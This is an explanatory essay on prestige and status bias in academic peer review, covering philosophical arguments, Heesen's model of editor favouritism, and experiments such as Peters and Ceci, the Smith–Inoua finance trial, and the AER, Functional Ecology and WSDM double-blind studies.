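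He may well be right, but he is going by reputation without having the text, which a reviewer does have. Levy says that better information should screen off prestige. A doctorate from Cornell is some evidence of a philosopher's ability, but a hiring committee that can look at the philosopher's later publications should go by those. Likewise, a reviewer should go by the manuscript wherever it is enough to judge the paper by. Levy's argument therefore works best for people deciding what to read, and for the parts of a paper that reviewers must take on trust.

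A reviewer of Levy's manuscript also worried about double counting. If Stanley became a professor at Yale because of the book, the professorship is not additional evidence that the book is good. Levy answers that every honour is a further filter, and that passing each one adds some evidence, though rapidly less each time. This is true if the people at Yale read the book and formed their own opinion. To the extent that they relied on its publisher and citations, the professorship only repeats evidence that Levy has already counted.

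Ballantyne and Celniker consider an author's track record irrelevant to judging a new manuscript, and they give several reasons to distrust it. A new project may involve different techniques and different collaborators. Researchers may work hard until they get tenure and then lower their standards. The visible record also includes only published papers, so it omits an author's failures.

These difficulties make a track record less useful as evidence, but they don't obviously make it useless. An insurer can set a sensible premium for young drivers without knowing which of them will crash, and an editor might know how a group of authors usually performs without knowing whether one of them has declined. An editor can also partly correct for the missing failures, because a journal has files on the papers it rejected. A reviewer who relies on memory can do neither. For such a reviewer, the name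 may be weak evidence that does more harm than good, because it invites double counting as well as bias from envy and friendship. That is a good reason to hide names even if they have some value as evidence.

Ballantyne and Celniker's distinction between vigilance tasks and interestingness tasks is more helpful here than a general verdict on names. In vigilance tasks, an author's name is evidence only about what reviewers cannot check themselves. In interestingness tasks it is better evidence, because fame attracts readers. Levy goes further and suggests that a paper's reception may be part of its value, because the debate it starts may be worth more than the paper.

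A prediction that readers will be interested in a paper can be self-fulfilling, though. If a journal publishes famous authors because it expects readers to notice them, readers will, and nobody will find out whether readers would have been as interested in a paper by an unknown author. A reviewer can therefore predict very accurately which papers will get attention while helping to direct that attention to the wrong ones.

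Ballantyne and Celniker accept that authors' names sometimes matter. If a Nobel laureate writes a paper repudiating her earlier work, the fact that she did that work is arguably relevant, although her arguments might still deserve a blind review. They also suggest that editors could assess papers without names, then look at the names only to choose between equally good papers. The name then counts only once, and can inform the judgement of how interesting a paper is without affecting the assessment of its methods.

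### Evidence that is unfair to use

Using an author's name as a cue to quality may be unjust even when the cue is accurate. In *Prestige Bias*, De Cruz (2018) examines the preference in academic philosophy for job candidates from prestigious departments and for papers in prestigious journals. She argues that employers may use prestige as an indicator of quality only if it is reliable and people of equal merit have equal access to it, and that it meets neither condition. Much of her argument also applies to reviewers who see names on manuscripts, though they are not her subject.

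De Cruz argues against treating prestige as a reliable sign of quality because employers sometimes prefer the candidate from the more prestigious department when another is equally good. This would show that employers give prestige too much weight, but prestige could still be a weak sign of quality whose importance they exaggerate. De Cruz also suspects that people often value prestige for its own sake, according to the abstract of an earlier talk that appears in Daily Nous' *Prestige Bias in Philosophy*. If so, some of the preference is not an inference about quality.

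De Cruz makes a stronger case that access is unequal. She analysed 1,254 appointments to tenure-track and permanent posts between 2012 and 2017, using a well-known ranking of philosophy departments. The top 20 departments made 97 of these appointments, 88 of them to philosophers with doctorates from top-20 departments and only one to a philosopher with a doctorate from an unranked department. She acknowledges that such figures are correlational and could partly reflect differences in ability, but argues that relying on prestige works against women, philosophers of colour and people from poorer families, who have less chance of entering prestigious departments.

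Unequal access to famous departments is unfair, and it also means that not having been at one is weak evidence about a person's ability, since many able people never get near one. Levy largely agrees about the injustice. He expects Harvard graduates to be more able than most, but largely because privilege helps people become able, and he concedes that treating prestige as evidence may often or even always be unjust. He adds that it is arguably rational to prefer a graduate of an obscure college to a Cornell graduate who has published equally well, because the first had more obstacles to overcome. For the same reason, an unknown author whose paper survives a harsh reading deserves extra credit.

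### Editors who know some of the authors

Fairness to authors can conflict with the quality of a journal. Heesen (2017) uses a mathematical model in *When journal editors play favorites* to separate two kinds of favouritism. *Connection bias* is an editor's tendency to accept more papers from authors they know. *Identity bias* is a tendency to treat authors differently because of an aspect of their identity, such as gender.

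In the model, each scientist submits one paper to a journal with one editor, who wants only to publish the best papers. The quality of each scientist's papers varies around a personal average. A reviewer's report gives the paper's quality plus or minus some random error. The editor knows the personal averages of some scientists. For the others, the editor knows only the average of the whole community.

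The model has three variances, which measure how widely things are spread. Let W be the variance among papers by the same author, B the variance among authors' averages, and E the variance of the error in reviewers' reports. The editor's best estimate of a paper's quality is then

- for an author the editor knows: (W × report + E × author's average) / (W + E)
- for an author the editor does not know: ((W + B) × report + E × community average) / (W + B + E)

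The editor accepts the paper if the estimate is above a threshold, which is the same for everyone.

In this example, all three variances are 1, the community average is 0 and the threshold is 1.5. Two authors each have a personal average of 2 and receive a report of 2, but the editor knows only one of them. The editor estimates the known author's paper at 2 and accepts it, but estimates the stranger's paper at 1.33 and rejects it. Being known can also hurt an author. If an author's average is −1 and the report is 2.5, an editor who knows the author estimates the paper at 0.75 and rejects it, while an editor who does not know the author estimates it at 1.67 and accepts it.

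Overall, however, the editor accepts a larger share of papers from people they know, even though these people are no better as a group. The editor knows more about how these authors differ from one another than about how strangers do, so estimates for known authors are more spread out in both directions. When a journal accepts fewer than half of its submissions, a wider spread puts more papers above the threshold. With the numbers above, the editor accepts 11.0 per cent of papers by known authors and 9.7 per cent of the rest.

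The accepted papers by known authors are also better on average, at 2.09 against 2.04. Connection bias therefore benefits the journal's readers in this model, although only slightly in this example. Heesen cites three studies that found that papers by authors with a connection to the editor were later cited more. This fits the model, but well-connected authors might also be cited more because of their connections.

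As in the calculation with likelihood ratios, the author's name matters less when the reviewer reads the paper better. As E approaches zero, the estimates for known and unknown authors both approach the reviewer's report, and the difference between the groups disappears.

Identity bias has the opposite effect on quality, because the editor underestimates the average of one group of authors and overestimates the average of everyone else, so some worse papers displace better ones. Accurate reports also reduce this effect. If the editor underestimates a known author's average by some amount, the estimate for the paper falls by that amount times E/(W + E), or half that amount when both variances are 1.

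Whether readers gain or lose overall depends on which bias is stronger. In a draft of the paper, Heesen (2016) calculated how strong identity bias would have to be to cancel the benefit of connection bias, using 32 combinations of variances and group sizes. In one combination, with very inaccurate reports, a journal with anonymous submissions would accept only 0.72 per cent of papers. Identity bias would cancel the benefit only if the favoured group's acceptance rate were 2.66 percentage points higher than the other group's, which would be an enormous bias at such a selective journal. In another combination, with accurate reports and an editor who knows 30 per cent of the authors, the journal would accept about 23 per cent of papers, and a difference of 2.23 points, quite a mild bias at that acceptance rate, would be enough. Nobody knows the true values for a real journal, so we can't tell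 from the model whether hiding names from editors would raise or lower the quality of what it publishes.

Heesen makes an exception for mathematics and parts of the humanities. A laboratory scientist's paper reports work the reader did not see, whereas a proof is complete on the page, so knowing who wrote it should not help. In such fields, connection bias would bring no benefit, and identity bias would still do harm. But Levy argues that philosophers also rely on trust, for example when they accept a premise from another discipline, or when their intuitions about a thought experiment are unclear and they learn that others found the case convincing. Even in mathematics, the exception depends on reviewers having time to check the whole proof, and the author's record may be informative about the parts they skip.

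Heesen still recommends hiding authors' names from editors, because he thinks editors who see them can treat authors unjustly. The stranger in the example wrote as well as the editor's acquaintance and received the same report, but was rejected. Heesen regards this as an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone as a knower, and thinks even a well-meaning editor commits it.

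In a reply to Heesen, McCutcheon proposes that editors keep the names but put more effort into reviewing papers by authors they do not know. In the example, cutting the error variance of strangers' reports from 1 to two-thirds would make the two groups' acceptance rates equal. If reviewers' errors are independent, an editor could do this by sending strangers' papers to three reviewers and acquaintances' papers to two. But the stranger with a personal average of 2 and a report of 2 would still get an estimate of only 1.5, compared with 2 for the acquaintance.

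## Experiments that change the name on one manuscript

Nobody could tell from the records of *The Physical Review* whether eminent physicists wrote better papers or had more lenient editors. Zuckerman and Merton's "draconian experiment" would separate these explanations by giving every referee the same paper. Since 1982, researchers have tried versions of it on psychology articles, an orthopaedics paper, a finance paper and a set of abstracts from six disciplines. Their results range from almost no effect to a nearly threefold difference in how often reviewers recommended rejection.

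### What the design can show

Suppose experimenters send one manuscript to 200 reviewers, and toss a coin to decide whether each copy carries a famous author's name or no name. A given reviewer might make one recommendation with the name and another without it, but the experimenters see only one of the two, so they cannot tell whether the name swayed any particular person. They can estimate its average effect, though, because the coin tosses make the two groups alike on average in severity, expertise and everything else:

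effect of the name = share rejecting with the name − share rejecting without it.

Both groups read the same text, so the quality of the paper cannot explain a difference in their rejection rates, though chance could. With 100 reviewers in each group and rejection rates near 50 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 14 percentage points about one time in twenty.

The comparison fails if the experimenters change something else along with the name, or if the name affects who finishes the review. For example, if a famous author's admirers are especially likely to send in their reports, the groups of reviewers are no longer alike.

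Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures the effect on one manuscript. Let V be the variance of the name's effect between manuscripts, M the number of manuscripts, and S the sampling error that comes from having a limited number of reviewers. As an estimate of the average effect across a whole field, the result has an error variance of roughly

V/M + S.

Recruiting more reviewers reduces S but not V/M. Suppose a famous name lowers the rejection rate by 15 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between manuscripts. An experiment on one manuscript could then easily show anything from a 45-point reduction to a 15-point increase, however many people reviewed it.

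An experiment that uses a borderline paper is likely to find a larger effect on rejection rates than one that uses a hopeless paper, even if a famous name improves reviewers' opinions equally in both cases. Suppose reviewers' opinions of a paper follow a bell curve, and the name improves every opinion by half a standard deviation. If half the reviewers would otherwise reject the paper, the name lowers the rejection rate to 31 per cent. If 95 per cent would otherwise reject it, the name lowers the rate only to 87 per cent.

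Harris and colleagues (2015) found such variation when they asked 899 professors at American schools of public health to rate four abstracts each. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports that the professors were more likely to refer a colleague to one of the abstracts when its authors were listed as coming from a rich country rather than a poor one. The results for the other three were inconclusive. A team that had tested only one abstract could have reported either result, depending on which abstract it picked. Trials on many real submissions avoid this problem, but researchers who have an AI system review a fixed manuscript thousands of times may still have too few manuscripts.

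The design also does not show that a status effect is an error, because reviewers who used the name exactly as Bayes' theorem requires would still make different recommendations with and without it.

Science's *Applicant's race or gender doesn't appear to influence NIH peer reviewers* describes an experiment in which reviewers re-evaluated grant proposals under altered names. The experimenters found no evidence of bias by race or gender. Some scientists objected to the implication that there was no bias, but the experimenters denied claiming this. All the proposals had already won funding, so the result may not hold for weaker ones.

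### Published articles under invented names

For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci selected one article from each of 12 well-regarded journals, all by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments. The journals let reviewers see authors' names and rejected about 80 per cent of submissions. Peters and Ceci replaced the names of the authors and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

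Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised the articles they were reading, which ended the review of three articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine. Sixteen of the 18 referees recommended against publication, in many cases because of "serious methodological flaws".

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the study with dozens of replies. For one of these, *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, Armstrong (1982) described the design to 22 professors as a proposed study and asked them to predict the outcome. On average, they expected the journals to detect 66 per cent of the articles and reject 42 per cent of those that reached review. The journals actually detected 25 per cent and rejected 89 per cent of those that reached review.

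The result is surprising, but the study had no control group. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original authors' names, so nobody knows how many the journals would have rejected anyway. Armstrong points out that one acceptance in nine (11 per cent) is not significantly different from the journals' usual 20 per cent, as one would expect if reviewing were "a game of chance". If every submission had a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, regardless of its merits or its author, the journals would reject at least eight of nine articles 44 per cent of the time.

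A pure lottery is an extreme assumption, because articles that have passed review once should do better than average the second time. If each had an even chance of passing again, the journals would reject eight or more only 2 per cent of the time. But the result is statistically compatible with any chance of passing again up to about 43 per cent. Given how often referees disagree, a second acceptance rate of 40 per cent under the original names would not be surprising. Armstrong still thought that bias against unknown authors and institutions was the best explanation, but wanted someone to repeat the study at journals that hide names, because names could not explain any rejections there.

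The invented institutions cause another problem. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, object that Peters and Ceci changed names and institutions together, and replaced real universities with invented places, some of them not even academic. A reviewer could be suspicious of the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential without caring about prestige. Armstrong noticed that the one accepted article listed a common male name, Wade Johnston, and a real institution, the University of North Dakota. However, a journal rejected another article that listed the same university.

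Huber and colleagues also suggest that the articles may no longer have been innovative by the time the journals received them again. Some others who replied went further and argued that the journals might have been right to reject them. The reviewers' stated reasons give little support to this, since by Armstrong's count they rejected none of the eight articles for adding nothing new.

Even if the names did cause the rejections, deference to experts may not have been the reason. *Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* repeats one of Peters and Ceci's own suggestions, that journals may draw more reviewers from some research communities than from others. Reviewers from the better-represented communities may prefer work by people like themselves.

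### Eminent surgeons or no names

Okike, Hug and colleagues (2016) added the missing control group in *Single-blind vs Double-blind Peer Review in the Setting of Author Prestige*. They fabricated an orthopaedics manuscript, planted errors in it and listed two eminent surgeons as its authors. They sent it to 256 reviewers and showed half of them the surgeons' names and institutions. Among the 119 who returned a report, 87 per cent of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68 per cent of those who did not.

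The reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods higher, although both groups read the same methods section. The two groups caught similar numbers of the planted errors, so the names do not seem to have worked mainly by making reviewers search less carefully. Those who saw the names may instead have been more forgiving of the faults they found, or more trusting about what they could not check. This conclusion is tentative because a count of errors is a crude measure of care and, with about 60 reviewers in each group, the comparison could miss a modest difference.

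Reviewers had some reason to trust experienced surgeons about work that the manuscript did not fully describe. No such work had been done, but the reviewers could not have known that.

Huber and colleagues object that an experiment with two conditions cannot separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of any name at all. Reviewers might be kinder to an identifiable person than to an anonymous manuscript, in which case an unknown surgeon's name would have helped too. Separating the two effects requires at least three conditions: a famous author, an unknown author and no author.

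### A Nobel laureate and a junior colleague

Huber and colleagues ran such an experiment on a real submission to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. The manuscript was a mainly theoretical paper on why markets are unstable when people can resell what they buy. Its two authors were both at Chapman University in California. Vernon Smith, who had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate, had 42. Both also co-wrote the study of the experiment, as did Stefan Palan, the journal editor who handled the paper.

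The editor invited more than 3,300 researchers who had recently published in finance journals and offered them the journal's usual $50 for a report. The invitation contained the paper's title and abstract. In some conditions it also named one of the two authors as the corresponding author. Reviewers never saw the other author's name. The paper had not appeared online, so reviewers could not search for its authors. Huber and colleagues assigned everyone at an institution to the same condition so that coworkers who compared invitations would not discover the experiment.

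The experiment had five conditions because an author's name can influence both who agrees to review a paper and what those reviewers think of it. If the invitation names Smith, the people who accept may already admire Smith's work, so their favourable reports would partly reflect who accepted. In three of the conditions, therefore, the invitation named nobody, and reviewers learned the author's name, if at all, from the manuscript.

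| Name in the invitation | Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 18% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 51% |

Huber and colleagues measured willingness to review by comparing replies to the three kinds of invitation. Among the people who answered, 38.5 per cent agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Smith's name clearly made people more likely to agree, while the small gap between Inoua's name and no name could easily be due to chance. Curiosity might explain Smith's advantage, since people can want to read a laureate's paper without expecting it to be good.

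The first three rows of the table show the name's effect on judgement. These reviewers had all received the same email, so the name could not have influenced their decision to accept the invitation. Dropout after they gained access to the manuscript was also similar across versions, with 76 to 79 per cent of those who consented to take part sending in a report.

The differences are large enough to change whether a paper is rejected. Suppose an editor consults two such reviewers, who judge independently, and rejects the paper if either recommends rejection. The paper would avoid rejection 12 per cent of the time under Inoua's name, 27 per cent with no name and 60 per cent under Smith's. From 2018 to 2020, the journal later published 93 per cent of the papers it sent back for revision after the first round.

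Reviewers for this journal had historically recommended rejection 36 per cent of the time. The paper did somewhat worse than a typical submission when it carried no name, and considerably better when it carried Smith's.

The reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, and their answers to all six were more favorable when they saw Smith's name. About a fifth of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name agreed that the paper contained new information, compared with about a third of those who saw no name and three-fifths of those who saw Smith's. The proportions who agreed that the data supported the conclusions were almost the same as these, so Smith's name raised ratings of soundness as well as of interest.

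Only 20 per cent of reviewers agreed that the figures and tables were appropriate when they saw Inoua's name, compared with 29 per cent when they saw no name and 62 per cent when they saw Smith's. Reviewers can see a table for themselves, so the laureate's name should make almost no difference to how they rate it.

Huber and colleagues suggest that a halo effect is responsible but acknowledge that their data cannot test this. Reviewers may instead have formed an overall verdict and then filled in the questionnaire to match it, in which case their answers about the tables would be weak evidence of how they reached it. Huber and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that personal loyalty or ambition played much part. Few of the 534 reviewers are likely to have known Smith, and since the reports were anonymous, nobody could win Smith's favour by writing a kind one.

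Smith and Inoua both wrote the manuscript, so it is harder to claim that the reviewers made a mistake. Reviewers who trusted the paper because Smith was an author were relying on a fact that those who saw only Inoua's name did not have. The two groups cannot both have been right about the paper on average, but each may have reasoned sensibly from what it knew. The blind group's 48 per cent only shows how reviewers judged the paper without a name, so it cannot be treated as the correct answer either.

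The effect of showing Inoua's name rather than no name is harder to interpret than the effect of showing Smith's, because Inoua's name may suggest an ethnic background or a nationality as well as an obscure author. Huber and colleagues say that discrimination by skin colour could have contributed to the results, since Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned.

It is also uncertain whether an unknown author is at a disadvantage in ordinary single-blind review, where the invitation often includes the name. When reviewers knew from the beginning that the paper was Inoua's, 52 per cent recommended rejection, which is not significantly more than the 48 per cent who did so when no name was given. Huber and colleagues think that people who agree to review an unknown author's paper are more lenient than average, and that this partly cancels the penalty. That is plausible, but the two groups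 who saw Inoua's name also learned it at different times, and seeing an unfamiliar name on the title page after an anonymous invitation might itself make a reviewer warier. The study was also too small to detect a difference of a few points. Smith's advantage over an anonymous author was large with either kind of invitation.

Huber and colleagues acknowledge that these results concern one manuscript in one field. Their 534 reports make S small, but M is still 1. The manuscript was also nearly ideal for producing a large effect, since the reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly over whether to reject it.

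### Universities and countries on six abstracts

Nielsen and colleagues tested more fields with a different cue. They emailed 95,317 scientists who had published at least three papers between 2015 and 2018, and about 7 per cent of those they reached completed the survey. The analysis covers 4,147 scientists in astronomy, cardiology, materials science, political science, psychology and public health. Everyone in a field read the same abstract, with one of three kinds of affiliation: an elite American university such as Harvard or MIT, a less prestigious American university, or a less prestigious university in a country with lower scientific standing. Nielsen and colleagues chose the less prestigious universities by matching them on the share of their papers among the 10 per cent most cited.

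Each scientist scored one abstract from 1 to 5 for originality, credibility, significance and clarity, giving a total between 4 and 20. The table below shows how much of the variation in these totals the affiliation explained. The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the affiliation had no effect.

| Field | Variation explained by affiliation | p-value |
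|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| Cardiology | 0.5% | 0.23 |
| Materials science | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| Political science | 0.1% | 0.59 |
| Psychology | 0.1% | 0.83 |
| Public health | 0.1% | 0.72 |

A study with few participants can miss a large effect, so a high p-value alone does not show that an effect is small. Nielsen and colleagues therefore tested whether they could rule out differences of more than 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on the scale. They could in 11 of 12 comparisons, all except elite versus less prestigious American universities in cardiology. When they pooled the fields, the plausible range narrowed to between −0.10 and 0.11 standard deviations.

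The scientists also answered yes or no to whether they would open the full text and whether they would choose the abstract for a talk at a selective conference. In public health, the odds of wanting to open the full text were 37 per cent lower for a less prestigious university abroad than for one in the United States. In political science, the odds of choosing the abstract for the conference were 39 per cent lower for an elite American university than for a less prestigious one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. These were the only two significant differences in 36 comparisons, including those of the ratings, and chance alone should produce about two. But the estimates for the yes-or-no questions are less precise than those for the ratings and do not rule out effects of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

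The study used six texts instead of one, but only one in each field. If cardiologists had reacted to prestige and astronomers had not, the difference might have come from the cardiology abstract rather than the field. Low participation is a further weakness, because scientists easily impressed by Harvard may have been less inclined to answer a survey from two Danish universities.

In the correspondence published with *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, one referee worried that names like Harvard and MIT would reveal the purpose of the experiment and lead people to hide their preferences. The researchers accepted the risk, but had tried to limit it by showing each participant only one abstract, so that participants could not compare affiliations.

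### Explaining the difference

If reviewers' opinions of the finance paper followed a bell curve, replacing Inoua's name with Smith's moved them by roughly one standard deviation. That shift is about ten times the largest effect on ratings consistent with Nielsen and colleagues' pooled estimate. The two studies differ in the strength of the cue, the length of the text, the stakes and the kind of judgement, and neither team varied any of these while holding the others constant. Some evidence within each study helps narrow down the explanations.

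The cues were very different. A Nobel Prize is strong evidence of one person's ability, whereas a university employs thousands of people of varying ability. Nielsen and colleagues also took their authors' names from researchers in unrelated disciplines, so participants had probably never heard of them. An unknown author at Harvard may seem more like an unknown author elsewhere than like a laureate. The orthopaedics experiment fits this explanation, because it also used eminent individuals. On the bell-curve assumption, the surgeons' names and Smith's name each improved opinions by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with no name. The similarity may be a coincidence, since one figure is based on recommendations to accept and the other on recommendations not to reject.

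A weak cue might also have no effect because nobody notices it. To test this, Nielsen and colleagues ended their survey by asking participants about the author's affiliation. The results were similar among those who answered correctly, so inattention does not explain the lack of an effect. They were also similar among scientists whose research was close to the subject of the abstract.

The larger effect came from the full paper, although by Bayes' theorem an author's standing should count for more when the reader knows less, and an abstract tells a reader much less than a full paper. Length could still increase the effect, because a long paper has more ambiguous passages for a reviewer to read charitably or harshly. But Smith's name also made people who had only the abstract more willing to review the paper. That decision resembles Nielsen and colleagues' question about opening the full text,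 which suggests that a strong enough cue can influence readers of an abstract too.

The survey had no consequences for anyone, whereas the finance reviewers were advising an editor about a real submission. Nielsen and colleagues think status effects could be larger when reviewers have more at stake, and one of their referees expected a light cue in an online survey to have a tiny effect. Higher stakes could also weaken status effects by making reviewers read more carefully and depend less on the name. None of these experiments tested either possibility. The finance reviewers also knew before they opened the manuscript that they were in a study of peer review, but the name still had a large effect.

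The kind of judgement explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. The survey mainly measured ratings of particular qualities rather than recommendations, but Smith's name changed both for the finance paper. The scientists in the survey also showed no consistent preference for prestigious universities even when they had to choose an abstract for a conference.

That leaves the strength of the cue as the most likely explanation, although the evidence for it is indirect and the finance paper may have been unusual. Researchers could test it directly and fairly cheaply by repeating the survey with the same six abstracts, putting a famous scientist's name on some copies and the name of an unknown scientist from the same university on the others.

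## Experiments that review the same submissions with and without names

Most experiments that change the name on a manuscript use only one or a few manuscripts, which may not be typical. A journal, conference or funder can avoid this problem by experimenting on its own submissions. It shows the real authors' names to some reviewers, hides them from others, and compares the results for well-known and lesser-known authors in each case. Since the late 1980s, researchers have run such experiments at an economics journal, an ecology journal, several conferences and the US National Institutes of Health.

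### One kind of review or both

In one design, the organisers randomly decide whether each paper's reviewers will see the authors' names. In the other, they send every paper to some reviewers who see the names and some who do not.

Neither design randomises who wrote a paper, so a famous author's papers may do better because they are better. The experimenters therefore look at whether the gap between famous and unknown authors is wider when reviewers can see names:

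status effect = (famous − unknown, names shown) − (famous − unknown, names hidden).

Suppose a journal accepts 40 per cent of famous authors' papers and 20 per cent of unknown authors' papers when reviewers see names. When reviewers don't see names, it accepts 33 per cent of the famous authors' papers and 22 per cent of the unknown authors'. The gap is 20 percentage points with names and 11 without, so the status effect is 9 points. The remaining 11 points might reflect better papers, or reviewers who guessed the authors. The subtraction removes any general leniency towards authors whom reviewers can identify, because that would raise both groups' acceptance rates.

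When each paper gets only one kind of review, the experimenters can follow it all the way to the editor's decision. However, the papers in one group may happen to be better than those in the other. Reviewing every paper both ways removes this source of error, because each paper is compared with itself. Let Q be the variance in scores due to the papers' quality, R the variance due to disagreement between reviewers, N the number of papers and k the number of reviewers per paper. If showing names has the same effect on every paper, the estimate of that effect has an error variance of

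- 4(Q + R/k)/N when each paper gets one kind of review
- 4R/(kN) when each paper gets both kinds, with half its reviewers in each.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, found a correlation of 0.38 between the scores that two blind reviewers gave the same conference paper. If the total variance is 1, then Q = 0.38 and R = 0.62. With four reviewers per paper, the second design would then need fewer than a third as many papers as the first to be equally precise.

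A conference that reviews each submission both with and without names still makes only one decision on it, so nobody can see what it would have decided with only one kind of report. Tomkins and colleagues accepted this limitation for an ethical reason. In an earlier version of their paper, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, they explain that they decided against splitting the papers into two groups because authors could reasonably complain that their group had hurt their chances.

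### Two journals that tossed a coin

Between 1987 and 1989, the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to single-blind or double-blind review. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports that when referees did not know who the authors were, they were more critical and the journal accepted fewer papers.

Blank found that hiding names made little difference to acceptance rates for authors at top-ranked universities, low-ranked universities and colleges. Authors at universities just below the top, and authors outside universities, had lower acceptance rates when referees could not see their names.

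Later summaries of Blank's result can give different impressions of who benefited from being named. Tomkins and colleagues describe the universities just below the top as "mid-tier", whereas *Editorial favoritism in economics?* gives their ranks as 6 to 50, below a top group of five. Many researchers would call a university ranked tenth prestigious, and Tomkins and colleagues counted the whole top 50 as "top universities" in their own conference experiment. Blank's result is therefore compatible with an advantage for prestigious universities, except perhaps the top five.

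The exception is surprising, because referees who deferred to prestige should have favoured the top five most. Perhaps these universities' papers were so widely known before submission that referees recognised them without names. Or the papers may have been so clearly good or weak that a little goodwill rarely changed the decision. The experiment could also have missed a real effect. If each form of review had covered 100 papers from the top five and the journal had accepted about 30 per cent of them, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of up to 13 percentage points.

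Academic prestige also does not easily explain the advantage for authors outside universities. Referees might have appealed to relevant expertise, for example by reasonably assuming that an economist at a central bank knows a lot about monetary data. But this group of authors is too mixed for the result to show whether referees reasoned this way.

The experiment cannot show which referees made better decisions. Laband points out in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* that this would require knowing what happened to the rejected papers. Laband also suggests that a referee who sees the author's name, even one who feels no particular loyalty to the author, might save time by using the average value of the author's earlier papers instead of working out what the new one contributes.

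Orley Ashenfelter, the journal's editor, had not expected the form of review to affect which papers it published. He believed that this finding, rather than the more ambiguous evidence about bias, persuaded the board to adopt double-blind review. *Rejecting Double Blind* (Jaschik, 2011) reports that the American Economic Association returned its journals to single-blind review in July 2011.

The journal *Functional Ecology* began a similar trial in September 2019. Fox (2019) announced it in *Single vs double-blind peer review*, writing that nobody knew whether, or how much, unconscious biases affected the journal's decisions. During the trial, the journal received 3,739 submissions and sent 1,432 to reviewers. All authors had to put identifying information on a separate title page, which the journal then attached to a random half of the papers. Authors in both groups therefore wrote under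 the same instructions, which is an advantage over removing names from finished manuscripts.

In Fox, Meyer and Aimé's *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023), reviewers gave higher ratings to papers whose first authors lived in richer countries or in countries with better average English, and editors were more likely to invite these authors to revise their papers, according to The Bookseller's *British Ecological Society to transition to anonymous peer review*. Some of this difference could reflect better-funded research or clearer writing. But the British Ecological Society, which publishes the journal, concludes in *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* that hiding names reduced bias among reviewers. Differences in quality or writing cannot explain that reduction, because they were present whether or not reviewers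 saw the title page. Hiding names did not change the differences between male and female authors.

An author's country is a rather indirect cue to status. A reviewer who sees an address in a poor country may doubt the laboratory's equipment, expect poor English or be prejudiced, and none of these is authority bias.

Editors usually follow their reviewers, so biased ratings can produce biased decisions even if editors are impartial. In *Editors Are Biased Too*, Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial's data to test for editor bias after allowing for reviewer bias and paper quality. They concluded that editors were also biased, and argued that journals should hide authors' names from editors too. Their conclusion depends on how accurately they measured quality. If editors can see merits that reviewers' ratings miss, and papers from some countries have more of those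 merits, impartial editors could look biased.

### Two kinds of reviewer at WSDM

Tomkins and Zhang were asked to chair the programme of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining that accepted 15.6 per cent of submissions. The conference had always used single-blind review, and they decided to test double-blind review before recommending a change.

The experimenters randomly divided the reviewers into two groups of 121. Reviewers first read the titles and abstracts and bid on the papers they were willing to review. Only one group could see the authors' names and affiliations at this stage. A computer program then used the bids to assign each paper two reviewers from each group. The experiment ended once the reviews were in, when everyone learned the authors' names and the usual discussion began. After withdrawals, 500 papers remained.

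Tomkins and colleagues counted authors as famous if they had published at least 100 papers and had at least three accepted at earlier WSDM conferences. Only 57 authors qualified, and 81 of the submissions had at least one of them as an author. The researchers defined "top companies" as Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook, whose employees wrote or co-wrote 90 papers.

The main analysis estimates how likely reviewers who saw names were to recommend acceptance. Because famous authors' papers might be better, it adjusts for quality, using the average assessment of the two reviewers who did not see names. It also adjusts for other features of the authors, such as their country. The table below shows how much each status cue multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation.

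| Status cue | Odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| Top university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Top company | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |

If a paper would otherwise have a 20 per cent chance of a favourable recommendation, these multipliers raise that chance to 29 per cent with a famous author, 28 per cent with an author at a top university and 34 per cent with an author at a top company.

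Of the three cues, fame is the closest to relevant expertise, because famous authors had already succeeded at this conference. An employer's name is weaker evidence of an individual's expertise, but the estimated effect of a top company's name was at least as large as that of fame. This might suggest that general prestige mattered as much as expertise, although the confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the cues. Reviewers could also have treated a company's name as evidence about the work, since a data-mining researcher at Google, for example, may have had unusually good data.

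Names also influenced which papers reviewers wanted to read. Reviewers who saw names bid on an average of 19.9 papers, compared with 24.9 for those who did not. Seeing names raised the odds of a bid by 17 per cent for papers from top companies and 13 per cent for papers from top universities, but had no clear effect for papers by famous authors. In *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*, Tomkins and Heavlin (2017) suggest that reviewers become more engaged when names are hidden. Another possibility is that reviewers who see names can be choosier, so they need fewer bids to find papers they want.

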